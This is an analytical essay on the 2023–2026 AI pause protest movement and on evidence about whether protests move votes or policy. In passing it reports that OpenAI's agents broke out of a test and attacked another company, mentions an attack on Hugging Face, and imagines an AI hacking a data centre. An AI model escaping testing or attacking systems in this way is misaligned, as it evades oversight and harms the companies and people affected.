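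Local organisers changed the demand again. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that, at the rally in downtown Denver, John Henry Williams called for a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres. People who oppose a nearby data centre and people who want an international ban on superintelligence can both carry a "freeze AI" sign, but a local planning board's decision may satisfy the first group.

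Many of Irreplaceable's 18 partner organisations are on the American left, and both senators it quotes, Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders, caucus with the Democrats. This makes it more likely that one political party will adopt the cause, which AI safety advocates already feared before 2023. PauseAI tries to use language that appeals across the political mainstream, but it did not organise the walkout and cannot control it. However, unions and national campaigning organisations have members and experience that the AI safety groups lack, and a movement that refused them would probably stay small.

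### Who comes to the marches?

Most of the early leaders and many of their supporters came from software, AI or effective altruism. Most of the leaders in 2026 still had these backgrounds, and Fournes, Miller and Trazzi had all worked on AI.

The February march in London attracted many others. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician proposed a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Several people thought most uses were frivolous, and many brought up data centres and water. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had filled the technology news that week, but the marchers the reporter asked about it had not been following it.

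The more traditional supporters came too. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed by how quickly they were improving. The speakers also varied. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

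The July march in San Francisco drew university students, long-time residents and people from the AI industry. One student, Aleesa Carbo, was taking part in MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, some of whom go on to work for Anthropic. Other marchers worried about jobs and told rf-news that recent tech layoffs were already affecting the city.

Students were prominent in the October walkout. Organisers expected people from MIT, Harvard and at least five other universities at the Boston rally, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). At the rally, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Genevieve Morrison, an environmental engineering student, organised the walkout at the Colorado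 School of Mines. She was concerned about the climate, students using AI to cheat, and computer science students entering a job market where employers no longer seemed to want them.

The TASS correspondent thought that the great majority of the crowd at PauseAI UK's march in November were young. The three marchers whom Yeni Şafak quoted, aged 24, 33 and 60, all talked about human extinction or the loss of human control. Another marcher told the TASS correspondent that the world should ban superintelligence as it had banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a comparison Meindertsma had made in 2023. So when PauseAI organises a march on its own, it may still attract mainly people who share its central fear.

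That conclusion rests on a handful of interviews with marchers whom reporters did not choose at random. No one seems to have surveyed the crowds properly. The closest available figure comes from the PauseAI Australia organiser, who estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. That estimate covers only people who join the group in one country, rather than everyone who attends a protest.

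For some of the younger volunteers, the cause has taken over much of their lives. Laiba Rehman put her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester on hold because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She said in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she cried about it a few times a week. She now volunteers for PauseAI and helped to organise its emergency protest after Coxon resigned. In San Francisco, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike in late November outside Anthropic's headquarters, where Reichstadter had held his a year earlier. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on 2 December that Callender was on his tenth day.

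## Do protests of this kind change opinion or policy?

Bigger crowds do not show that protests work, because people are more likely to march when opinion is already moving their way. A protest and a later change of policy may therefore have the same cause. To isolate the protest's effect, researchers look for something that affects turnout but is otherwise unrelated to politics, and the best they have found is rain.

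### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies in more than 500 American counties on 15 April 2009, the deadline for tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that had less, adjusting for each county's likelihood of rain in April. One day's weather is close to random, so any later political difference between wet and dry counties probably came from the rallies.

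In the 2010 midterm elections, the share of the population that voted Republican was about one percentage point higher in the dry counties, where it averaged 15 per cent. The Democratic vote hardly changed. People in dry districts were also about six points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, and members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found no combined effect as large.

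If rain affected the vote only by keeping people away from the protests, each extra protester brought the Republicans between twelve and thirteen votes. This estimate is less certain than the difference between wet and dry counties, because rain can also shorten a rally and spoil the mood of those who attend.

Madestam and colleagues thought the 2009 Tea Party rallies worked more through personal contact than by showing politicians what voters wanted. Rain changed the size of the crowds but was unrelated to voters' wishes, and the effect on members of Congress did not fade as better information arrived. Counties where it stayed dry on the day had about 13 per cent more local organisers a year later, and their 2010 rallies were roughly twice as big as they would otherwise have been. This is encouraging for PauseAI, which uses protests partly to find and train organisers.

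### Five natural experiments

Michael Dickens, the donor who reviewed AI policy charities in 2024, later looked for other studies of this quality. In *Do Protests Work*, he disclosed his gift to PauseAI US and said he would prefer to find that protests work. He found five natural experiments, all American:

| Protest | Outcome | Change linked to better weather | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican share of the vote | +1.55 points | Rain in one county is not independent of rain next door |
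| Riots after Martin Luther King's murder, 1968 | Democratic share among white voters | −5.56 points | Covers only violent protest |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic share of the vote | +2.7 points | Rain a month before the protests predicted nearly as much |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.48 points | Rain did not predict turnout, so the study used a mix of weather measures |
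| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable environmental attitudes | +0.90 points | Statistically clear only among people under 20 |

(Dickens dates the Tea Party result to the 2012 election, but it concerns 2010.)

He left Black Lives Matter out of his main estimates. Rain on days when nobody was protesting should not predict the vote, but it did in six of the nine earlier periods the study tested. The Earth Day study passed the same kind of test. It also found that places with good weather on 22 April 1970 had fewer birth defects in the 1980s, presumably because the demonstrations had increased support for pollution controls.

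Dickens could calculate the effect of each protester on vote share only from the Tea Party and Women's March studies. Combining them, he estimated that if another 1 per cent of the population protested, the vote share of the side they supported would rise by about 12 percentage points. To account for possible unpublished studies that found no effect, he added an imaginary study with a result of zero for each real one. The estimate then fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

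Dickens was still 90 per cent confident that protests work "in certain contexts". This is reasonable if it means that large, peaceful protests sometimes win votes, but it is not an estimate of the chance that a march for an AI pause will succeed.

The evidence that protests affect policy is weaker than the evidence that they affect votes. *Protest Outcomes Literature Review*, by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, found moderate support for effects on public opinion, public discussion and voting. Its results on policy were mixed and depended heavily on political institutions and existing public opinion. A commenter on the forum post *Protest Movements* objected that the lab had judged the strength of evidence by counting studies. Counting does not help much if most of the studies share a flaw. Dickens found that the lab had several times treated a correlation as a cause,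 but he thought its overall conclusions were about right.

Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites research in which American states with more climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, while the number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference. The researchers controlled for residents' ideology, but this is still a correlation. People who care about the climate may both protest more and vote for cleaner energy, so the protests may not have caused the lower emissions.

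### Peaceful protest and riots

The 1968 result comes from Omar Wasow, a political scientist who studied black-led protests in the United States. He compared similar counties with and without a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, nearby nonviolent protests were linked to a rise of about 1.6 points in the vote for the Democrats, the party more closely associated with civil rights. Nearby violent protests were linked to a fall of 2.2 to 5.4 points.

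Wasow attributed the contrast to press coverage. Newspapers tended to write about rights when peaceful protesters faced violence from police or mobs, and about crime and order when the protesters were violent. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963, a year of mass nonviolent protest.

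Wasow used rain to test how violent protests affected the 1968 presidential election. After Martin Luther King Jr.'s murder on 4 April, 137 violent protests broke out, fewer of them where it rained. In November, the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, did better among white voters in places where rain had prevented violence. Rain before the murder, or later in April, did not predict how they voted. When Wasow simulated the election without the violent protests, Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

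Wasow had no such test for nonviolent protest, so his evidence on it is weaker than his evidence on violent protest. Dickens pointed out that people may have protested where voters were already moving towards the Democrats. In an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos urged caution about applying Wasow's findings today, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

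Wasow's result is more relevant to the attack on Sam Altman's home than to Stop AI's blockades, because chaining the doors of a closed office has little in common with a riot. One attack is much less violence than 137 riots, but it could still lead the press to write about public safety instead of AI.

### From hundreds of thousands of people to a few hundred

The average Tea Party county had 815 protesters. Among AI pause protests, only the London march of November 2026 may have been larger, and only if the higher estimate is right. Faunalytics' *Protest Movements* raises the same difficulty for animal advocates, noting that researchers usually study movements much larger than the average one.

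If each of the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 had moved as many votes as a Tea Party protester, the march would have moved about 3,800 votes, or fewer than six per British constituency. It is also unclear who would have received those votes. The Tea Party could help Republicans who shared its aims, but no major British party was offering voters an AI pause.

Small protests may also be less effective per person. When rain reduced the Tea Party's crowds, local newspapers printed 20 to 25 per cent fewer articles about the movement that week. Editors seem to want a crowd of a certain size before they report a protest. A new kind of protest can get coverage without a large crowd, as PauseAI's first one did with seven people, but Meindertsma found that journalists soon lost interest.

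Dickens adds that the movements in his review can't have been far outside the range of acceptable opinion, since hundreds of thousands of people joined them. A more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. Polls suggest that the public doesn't see a pause as especially radical, though it may see a permanent ban or the closure of OpenAI that way.

Campaigners sometimes answer that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, which is partly true. The protests in Hong Kong in 2019 and after George Floyd's murder in 2020 became enormous within weeks, without a long series of slightly larger marches, but they also drew on existing organisations and activists. PauseAI trains volunteers to be ready for such a moment.

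### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Fairly small protests helped to stop a profitable technology in at least one case, the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. In *Go Mobilize*, Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, asked what that campaign could teach people who want an AI pause. He spent 70 to 80 hours on its history and surveyed six historians.

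In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of GM technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to it rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Several governments banned GM crops that the European Union (EU) had approved, and the big supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. From 1999 to 2002 the EU approved no new GM crops. Harrison found no protest in the late 1990s that involved tens of thousands of people. Small groups made the news by occupying the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading seed company, in superhero costumes, or by protesting naked at a food summit.

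However, other factors helped the protesters against GM food in Europe. Press coverage became more hostile after the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM food. Green parties sat in several governments. A few countries could block approval for the whole European Union, and shoppers could easily refuse a product that offered them little.

AI campaigners lack most of these advantages. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, although a pause would not take existing ones away. In 2023, when OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT, Harrison doubted that boycotts would work, because the companies were not building their models for short-term profit and gave many of them away. Companies that plan to sell shares to the public may care more about their customers and reputation. GM crops also had little military importance, so no government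 feared a rival would use them to dominate the world.

A commenter complained that Harrison had not mentioned the scientific consensus that GM crops are safe, and Harrison agreed that Europe had overregulated them. The GM case therefore suggests that protest can help stop a technology whether or not it is dangerous.

Harrison concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because no party in power supported one. He also thought much would depend on "trigger events" that suddenly make a problem vivid to the public. One of his hypothetical examples was an AI that tried to hack into a data centre. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was quite close to that, and volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI surged after it and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Trigger events therefore seem to have made the problem vivid to the public, as Harrison described. In Europe, the moratorium came about three years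 after the trigger events, so it is too early to say whether laws will follow.

### Do disruptive groups help moderate ones?

GM campaigners also destroyed crops in test fields, often in secret. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison thinks the sabotage contributed to the fall by making trials expensive, and one British wheat trial needed another £180,000 for security. Stop AI's blockades cannot put that kind of financial pressure on OpenAI, so they have to work mainly through their effect on other people.

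The blockades could hurt or help PauseAI. People who dislike the blockades may decide that everyone who wants to stop AI is a fanatic, or they may find PauseAI reasonable by comparison, which would be a positive radical flank effect.

Studies of other movements tend to support the second possibility. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg examined radical tactics in the animal rights and climate movements. According to Harrison, these tactics made the moderate faction look less extreme and won it more support. Social Change Lab conducted national polls about Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads, and found that disruptive protests had increased support for mainstream climate organisations.

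Comparison with a radical group can help a moderate one only if people can tell them apart. British people had known the main environmental charities for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. Few people have heard of PauseAI, and even on the Effective Altruism Forum someone blamed it for an interruption by Stop AI. Any benefit from Stop AI's blockades may therefore go to better-known or more obviously professional organisations, such as ControlAI, rather than to PauseAI. Even if the positive effect is real, it makes sense that PauseAI is careful to distance itself from Stop AI, because the effect depends on people noticing the difference.

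More support for moderate groups may not change policy. Harrison found the wider research on disruptive protest mixed, and warned that protests could alienate the many AI company employees who worry about AI. Other movements have rarely faced this risk, and GM protesters had no such allies at Monsanto. In a report commissioned by Rethink Priorities, Dickens was less worried that advocacy in general would backfire. He reasoned that if peaceful protest does not reduce support, milder forms of advocacy probably don't either. But he admitted that people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he did not understand why.

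### Direct evidence about AI

Most direct evidence about AI concerns what people read and believe, not what they do after seeing a protest. Harrison cites experiments by the Existential Risk Observatory in which media coverage of extinction risk made people more supportive of a pause. The Observatory's founder sits on PauseAI's board, so an independent replication would be useful. Participants in an experiment also have to look at the material, while most people never see a given protest or an article about it.

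Outside experiments, publicity has had less obvious effects. Harrison describes a study of Twitter posts which found that people paid more attention to AI after ChatGPT's release, but that their feelings about it did not change significantly. In April 2023, 69 per cent of Americans told the pollster YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. By July, after the extinction statement and the first PauseAI protests, support had fallen to 61 per cent. The protests involved only a few dozen people, so a change of that size, in either direction, should not be attributed to them.

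Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public regard AI as a threat, according to Transformer's article on the February march. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, spoke about these weapons at the march. The subject may attract supporters, but a pause on training the largest general models would not stop armies from building weapons with simpler systems.

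Harrison thought campaigners should talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, because successful movements usually tell people who has wronged them. Protesters against GM crops, for example, called Monsanto "Monsatan". He suggested pointing out that technology executives acknowledge the risk of extinction and carry on anyway. This advice is closer to Elmore's style than to PauseAI's, although the villains he had in mind were mostly companies. He based it on theories of social movements, not on tests of AI messages.

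PauseAI's own evidence that protests work is mainly press coverage and politicians' responses. In May 2023 the BBC, TIME and several other outlets reported the small protest at Altman's London talk. But Altman was touring the world and had just met the prime minister, so the press was writing about him anyway. The protesters probably got some of those stories to mention the risk of extinction, which is an achievement for a handful of people, though the coverage alone does not show that any readers changed their minds.

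The letter that 60 British parliamentarians signed is better evidence, because they probably would not have criticised Google DeepMind together unless PauseAI had asked them to. But the letter was about safety reports, not a pause.

PauseAI could test its methods quite cheaply. It could first ask supporters to email a randomly chosen half of a parliament, then compare how many members in each half signed a letter or agreed to a meeting. It could also check whether searches about AI risk rise in cities where it has just marched. The Climate Emergency Fund's review cites a similar study that found large increases in climate searches in 46 countries after the 2019 school strikes.

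### Do voters have any leverage?

Even if protests change public opinion, that opinion may have little influence on AI development. A few companies decide whether to train the next model, and the governments that could stop them want the money and military power that AI may bring. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or no independent influence on American policy. AI regulation seems to fit this pattern. When Dickens wrote his report for Rethink Priorities, regulation was popular with the public but unpopular in Congress and the Trump administration.

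Dickens thought public support still made regulation more feasible. He was encouraged by SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that passed the state legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. The bill's history also supports the sceptical view, since one person could block a bill that required far less than a pause.

PauseAI replies that politicians can ignore polls, but not organised voters who will remember what they did. The Tea Party study supports this. Members of Congress responded to protests in their own districts, and Democratic incumbents were more likely to retire where it had not rained on the rallies. But those politicians had reason to fear losing their seats. According to Harrison, fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023, though equally few named Medicare or Social Security, which voters clearly care about.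 The comparison supports PauseAI's argument for organising more than it shows that voters cared about AI in 2023, because retired people are organised and politicians know they vote.

Protesters also need allies in office. Harrison cites a survey of 120 experts on social movements, in which 67 per cent thought a sympathetic government was at least quite important to a protest's success. AI campaigners have more political allies than they did in 2023, including the senators behind the AI Risk Evaluation Act, but none of them leads a government.

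The treaty PauseAI wants would achieve little without China, where protest is less likely to change policy because leaders do not have to win competitive elections. The natural experiments all come from the United States, and Social Change Lab had little confidence that protest achieves its aims in the Global South. Voters elsewhere might push their governments to negotiate with China, but whether China agreed would depend on how dangerous its own leaders thought AI was. Protesters in London can hardly influence that view, so scientists and diplomats would have to do most of the persuading.

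### Who gets the credit for the calls to slow down?

In 2026 some people building AI began to sound more like the protesters. Anthropic saw benefits in being able to slow development, and Irreplaceable filled its page for the October walkout with warnings and calls to slow down from inside the leading companies. Protesters had been demanding a slowdown for three years, but that alone does not show that they caused the change.

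*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), which draws on brief research into earlier campaigns against technologies, defines the effect of protest as the chance that something happens with the protests minus the chance that it would have happened without them. It puts that difference at between 5 and 15 percentage points for the removal of nuclear weapons from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s. To take invented numbers for AI, suppose that after a summer of serious incidents, protests raised the chance of executives calling for slower development from 60 to 65 per cent. If the executives then made the call, the protesters would deserve only a small part of the credit.

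Even without protests, there was probably a substantial chance that AI executives would call for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023, one week after seven people gathered in Brussels for PauseAI's first protest, so they acknowledged the danger without pressure from a mass movement. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, which gave executives another reason for concern. An executive might also call for a general slowdown for commercial reasons, because it would restrain competitors too.

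The incidents also increased the protests, so the surge in sign-ups and the executives' statements may both be responses to the same events. In the Tea Party study, rain made it possible to separate the effect of protests from other causes, but nothing comparable is available here. Comparing companies does not help much either, because OpenAI was both a frequent target of protests and the company whose agents had escaped.

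Testimony from inside the companies would be much more convincing. Harrison gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video, where the effect of a protest can be traced. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the contract, and within months Google announced that it would not renew it. To credit the AI protesters with something similar, one would want employees to say that a march or a conversation outside the office led them to speak up, or company documents that discuss the protests before the change in policy. It would also help if executives had changed their position after the February march but before the July attack.

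Protesters may have had a less direct influence by making it easier for employees of AI companies to say what they already thought. Fournes believes many people keep quiet because they think they are alone. A researcher who walks past a crowd demanding a pause may feel less strange asking for one at work. Surveys of these companies' staff, repeated over several years, could test this.

It would be easier to measure how the protesters used the incidents than whether they influenced the executives. PauseAI had been emailing legislators since February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. If its organising made a difference, legislators who had already heard from many worried constituents should have responded to the attack sooner, or asked for stronger measures, than similar colleagues who had heard from few.

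## Does the growth reveal a demand for public action that had gone unmet?

Some supporters read the growth since 2023 as evidence that AI safety advocates had underestimated the public for years. In their view, many people would have acted on AI risk before 2023 if anyone had asked them, but the field habitually addressed only experts and officials, which left the public with no way to act. Large crowds in 2026 cannot prove what people would have done before 2023, because many of those who marched may only recently have started to worry.

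In their research on the Dutch peace movement, Klandermans and Oegema distinguished four reasons why people stay away from a mass demonstration: they don't sympathise with the movement, nobody has tried to recruit them, they lack motivation, or something practical stops them. Strictly speaking, unmet demand consists of people held back only by the second reason, who agree with the cause and are willing and free to attend but haven't been asked. A poll that measures sympathy can't count these people.

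At least a few people wanted public action and could find little of it. In PauseAI's early days, someone with no role in effective altruism wrote an angry post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking who was organising the marches, leaflets and advertisements about a danger that might end the world. The writer had found only PauseAI, which had one protest coming up, and begged the AI safety field to "give ordinary people a chance". But the writer seems to have learnt of the danger only recently, so the post is better evidence of demand in 2023 than of earlier demand.

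### Three rival explanations

Events may have created the demand later. Organisers, with some money, may have created activity that would not otherwise have happened. Or the first members may have come from the existing AI safety community, in which case the early growth says little about the public. All of these could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Members | Effect of adding organisers |
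|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet demand | A rush as soon as a group exists | Ordinary people who had worried for years | Large from the start |
| Events | Jumps after incidents, little growth between them | People who mention a recent event | Small before an incident, large after it |
| Organisers and money | Growth after hiring or new funds | Whoever the organisers can reach | Steady, until the organisers leave |
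| Existing community | An early burst, then a ceiling | AI researchers, engineers, effective altruists | Small once the community is used up |

The timing fits poorly with the claim of unmet demand. PauseAI gathered nearly 300 members within three weeks of its first protest, but most had only joined a chat server, and its crowds stayed at around 20 people into 2024. Attendance in San Francisco, where the arguments about AI risk are unusually well known, had been "about constant (25-40)", an organiser admitted in *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* in 2025. The organisers had meanwhile added locations and built up their infrastructure. Yet 69 per cent of Americans had supported a six-month pause in April 2023. If a large part of the public had been ready to act, more than a few dozen people should have turned up.

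Defenders of the claim that demand had gone unmet can answer that hardly anyone had heard of PauseAI, so nobody had asked most of that 69 per cent to take part. This is a fair answer, but it makes the claim hard to test because it could explain any small turnout.

The years before 2023 also offer little support for the claim. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the New York Times bestseller list in 2014, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, so its argument had a large audience. Yet none of its readers seems to have started a protest group for nine years. Meindertsma, who was one of them, worried for several years but founded PauseAI only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. People inside the field could withhold encouragement and money, but they could not stop outsiders from protesting.

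The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation better explain the surge of volunteers at PauseAI that followed. Yet there is little sign that a new majority formed that summer. In October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, close to the 61 to 69 per cent who had supported a pause in 2023. The questions differed, so these figures cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the events mostly turned existing sympathisers into volunteers. If so, the public had long been sympathetic but had not been ready to act.

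Alarming events do not draw large crowds by themselves. On 17 September 2026, soon after Coxon resigned, protesters held a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) puts attendance at about two dozen. The march in July had drawn more than 200. A Thursday morning is a bad time for people with jobs, and a march planned for weeks will usually draw more people than a smaller rally. But if events were enough to produce protesters, turnout that week should have been among the highest.

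Money explains very little of the growth, since PauseAI's budget works out at roughly $13,000 per country per year and its French members pay to belong. The work of individual organisers explains more. Fournes worked full time without pay for two years, mostly on the French chapter, which became the federation's first self-sustaining one. PauseAI also admits that some local groups ended because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away. If many people in those places had been eager to act, somebody would probably have taken over.

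Irreplaceable's walkout shows how quickly organisers can work when they can draw on existing groups. Irreplaceable was less than three months old, but it had partners with members of their own, such as the Campus Climate Network. In a review of research on protest, the social psychologist Bert Klandermans writes that organisers can use existing networks, such as unions and churches, or build new ones. Existing networks are easier to use because they already have ways to reach their members. Klandermans (2015) adds in *Collective Action* that new networks are more reliable once built. PauseAI has mainly built its own. Comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of existing networks, though, because Irreplaceable started just after the attack on Hugging Face, when any organiser would have found recruiting easier.

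PauseAI's best evidence of unmet demand is its mid-2026 report that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, which would not happen if organisers had to create all the interest themselves. But a very small staff can fall behind with around 200 applicants a month, and these were spread across more than fifteen countries, or about 13 per country. Some chapters had room for more. PauseAI was also appealing for money, which may have given it a reason to emphasise the backlog. The backlog is good evidence that PauseAI could use more organisers in 2026, but it shows little about how many people were waiting for a chance to act in 2022.

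Many of the first members came from the existing community, and the German chapter still finds some local leaders through effective altruist and AI safety groups. Transformer described the crowd at the San Francisco march in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. One sign called for a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the words OpenAI's board had used when it dismissed Altman. Only someone who followed the company closely would have understood it. But PauseAI says most of its early volunteers were new to advocacy, and the February march in London had already reached well beyond the field.

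This explanation is also compatible with part of the original claim. Elmore and Miller came from inside the community and wanted to address the public. The quiet norm probably restrained people like them more than it restrained strangers, because speaking out could embarrass their colleagues and funders. So before 2023 there was probably an unmet demand among a fairly small number of people close to the field, though the record does not establish one among the public.

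Better evidence would require questioning people before and after a protest, including those who stayed away. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of a national climate demonstration, says that researchers rarely compare people who attended with people who didn't, because such a study is hard to organise. Nobody seems to have done one on an AI protest.

### 173 million sympathisers and about 1,200 marchers

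Far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than have acted on that view. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said its pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. The 64 per cent represents about 173 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want the government to slow it down, but a CBS News survey in September found that Americans generally did want to slow it down.

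If the October walkout drew about 1,200 people, the rough figure that San Francisco's turnout would imply, the share who took part was:

1,200 ÷ 173,000,000 ≈ 0.0007 per cent

One person turned out for every 144,000 who thought AI was moving too fast. If the true turnout was ten times higher, the ratio was still only about one in 14,000.

Most people who sympathise with a cause do not protest for it. According to Klandermans, even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6 to 7 per cent of people said they had taken part in a lawful demonstration for any cause in the previous year. If 6.5 per cent of the 173 million protested in a year, all of them about AI, about 11 million would take part, and it would be normal for the other 162 million not to.

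But the comparison with other causes doesn't fully account for the gap between 1,200 and 11 million. The pause movement is still small even compared with other protest movements. The Tea Party's rallies of 2009 drew more than 360 times as many people as this estimate for the walkout.

The economist Mancur Olson gave one reason why people who want a change leave the work to others. If a pause prevents a catastrophe, everybody benefits, including those who stayed at home, so a person who considers only what she herself gains and loses will let somebody else march. Klandermans objects that this theory explains why people stay away but not why anyone protests. Some protesters want to act as members of a group, express their views or vent their anger, and they may come even when they doubt that they will win.

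Whether people protest also depends on how many others they expect to attend. A small protest is unlikely to achieve much, so anyone who expects one has less reason to go. If enough people think this way, turnout will be low. This may partly explain why an early PauseAI protest drew thousands fewer people than it could have.

### What separated the volunteers in Freedom Summer?

Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer shows that belief is not enough to make people take part, even when they have already volunteered. McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went to Mississippi in 1964 with those of 241 who withdrew. Those who went had more of the personal ties and past activism that PauseAI stresses, and they also belonged to more organisations.

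The study covered only people with enough conviction to apply, so it does not show that conviction is unimportant. About three-quarters of the applicants went, a higher share than any movement could expect from everyone who agrees with it in a poll. But the findings apply to most people who worry about AI, because they know nobody in PauseAI, may belong to no organisation that campaigns on the subject, and in many cases have never been to a protest. Joining one is a much bigger step for them than joining a walkout is for a nurse whose union asks her to.

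McAdam's findings also show that the claim of unmet demand is ambiguous. People who "would have acted if asked" might mean people who would respond to a stranger's leaflet, or people who would go along with a close friend. Almost any popular cause has many people of the second kind, so their existence would not be evidence of unusual demand for action on AI. To show that, campaigners would need evidence that a given number of invitations brings more people to AI protests than to protests about, say, housing, and no such figures seem to exist.

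### Worries people keep to themselves

Fournes believes that many people keep quiet because they think they are alone, which is another possible explanation for the gap. Once a few speak up, others find it easier to do the same, and privately held opinions can surface very quickly in what theorists call a preference cascade.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who all want a pause, the first will protest alone, the second will join if one person is already protesting, the third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. But if the second person also needs to see two people protesting before she joins, nobody joins the first. Turnout falls from 100 to one, even though all 100 still want a pause.

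So the small crowds of 2023 and 2024 could have hidden a large demand, and a single shocking event could later have brought people out without changing many minds. This fits the summer of 2026 quite well. But the crowds could also have been small because there was no hidden demand. The theory is a reason not to treat low turnout as conclusive, but it isn't evidence that people were waiting to act.

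It also fits some worries better than others. Nearly two-thirds of the country agrees that AI is moving too fast, so saying this to a friend takes little courage. An experienced PauseAI volunteer wrote in *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* that passers-by were most suspicious when they took him for a supporter of AI, and that the most resistance came from people who thought social change was impossible.

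Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, seems to be in that position. He told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, and that he feared for his job, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Klandermans's account, people who feel powerless are more likely to feel fear, which discourages them from protesting, while people who think they can have an effect are more likely to feel anger, which motivates them to protest. Someone like Theusch may need to see a campaign win something more than he needs to learn that other people agree with him.

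People probably have more reason to hide a fear of extinction, especially inside the AI companies, because it can still sound strange to colleagues. A cascade of employees admitting that fear could matter a great deal without producing a large march.

### Do movements usually begin with small protests?

If small protests are a necessary stage before big ones, PauseAI's early turnout is weak evidence of how much support it could eventually find. One of its defenders argued in the 2025 forum thread that small protests were "the only way to get to big protests". A participant in the campaigns against SOPA, an American bill on internet piracy, and Stuttgart 21, a German railway project, disagreed. He knew some of the core organisers and did not remember months of small protests beforehand. By his account, the first protests were already quite big, grew for about a month and then shrank.

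He thought press coverage and social media discussion usually came first. He expected a protest movement that had not grown substantially for many months to stay small, and saw little value in having started early. He thought an early start might even make people slightly immune to the message.

Other participants replied that both campaigns had inherited more than he acknowledged. Southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest, and its activists already knew how to oppose a large building project. One participant cited the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which led to mass protests in Germany, where the environmental movement was strong, but to almost none in some other countries that had seen the same news. On this view, small groups can be useful even if they hardly grow before such an event.

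A third position was that the public has to know about a problem before a small protest can grow into a big one. The critic who held this view argued that passers-by who had never heard of the danger might take the protesters for cranks, and asked for evidence that PauseAI's protests helped. The defender had no good data, but was confident in a general model of social change. A volunteer suggested collecting data by going out with leaflets and a clipboard.

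The sceptic's forecast was partly wrong, because AI protests grew after months of roughly constant attendance. But in San Francisco the larger marches came from a new group, Stop the AI Race, and the nationwide walkout relied heavily on climate, student and labour organisations. This supports the view that big protests need existing networks, but gives less support to the idea that those networks must come from earlier, smaller protests on the same subject. The clearest case of small protests growing into bigger ones is PauseAI UK in London, but it had partners for its first large march.

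### A demand for a pause, or for something else?

People who want action on AI do not necessarily want it because of extinction. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October 2026 asked Americans about several dangers, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a high risk of each:

| Danger | Share who saw a high risk |
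|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People becoming unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
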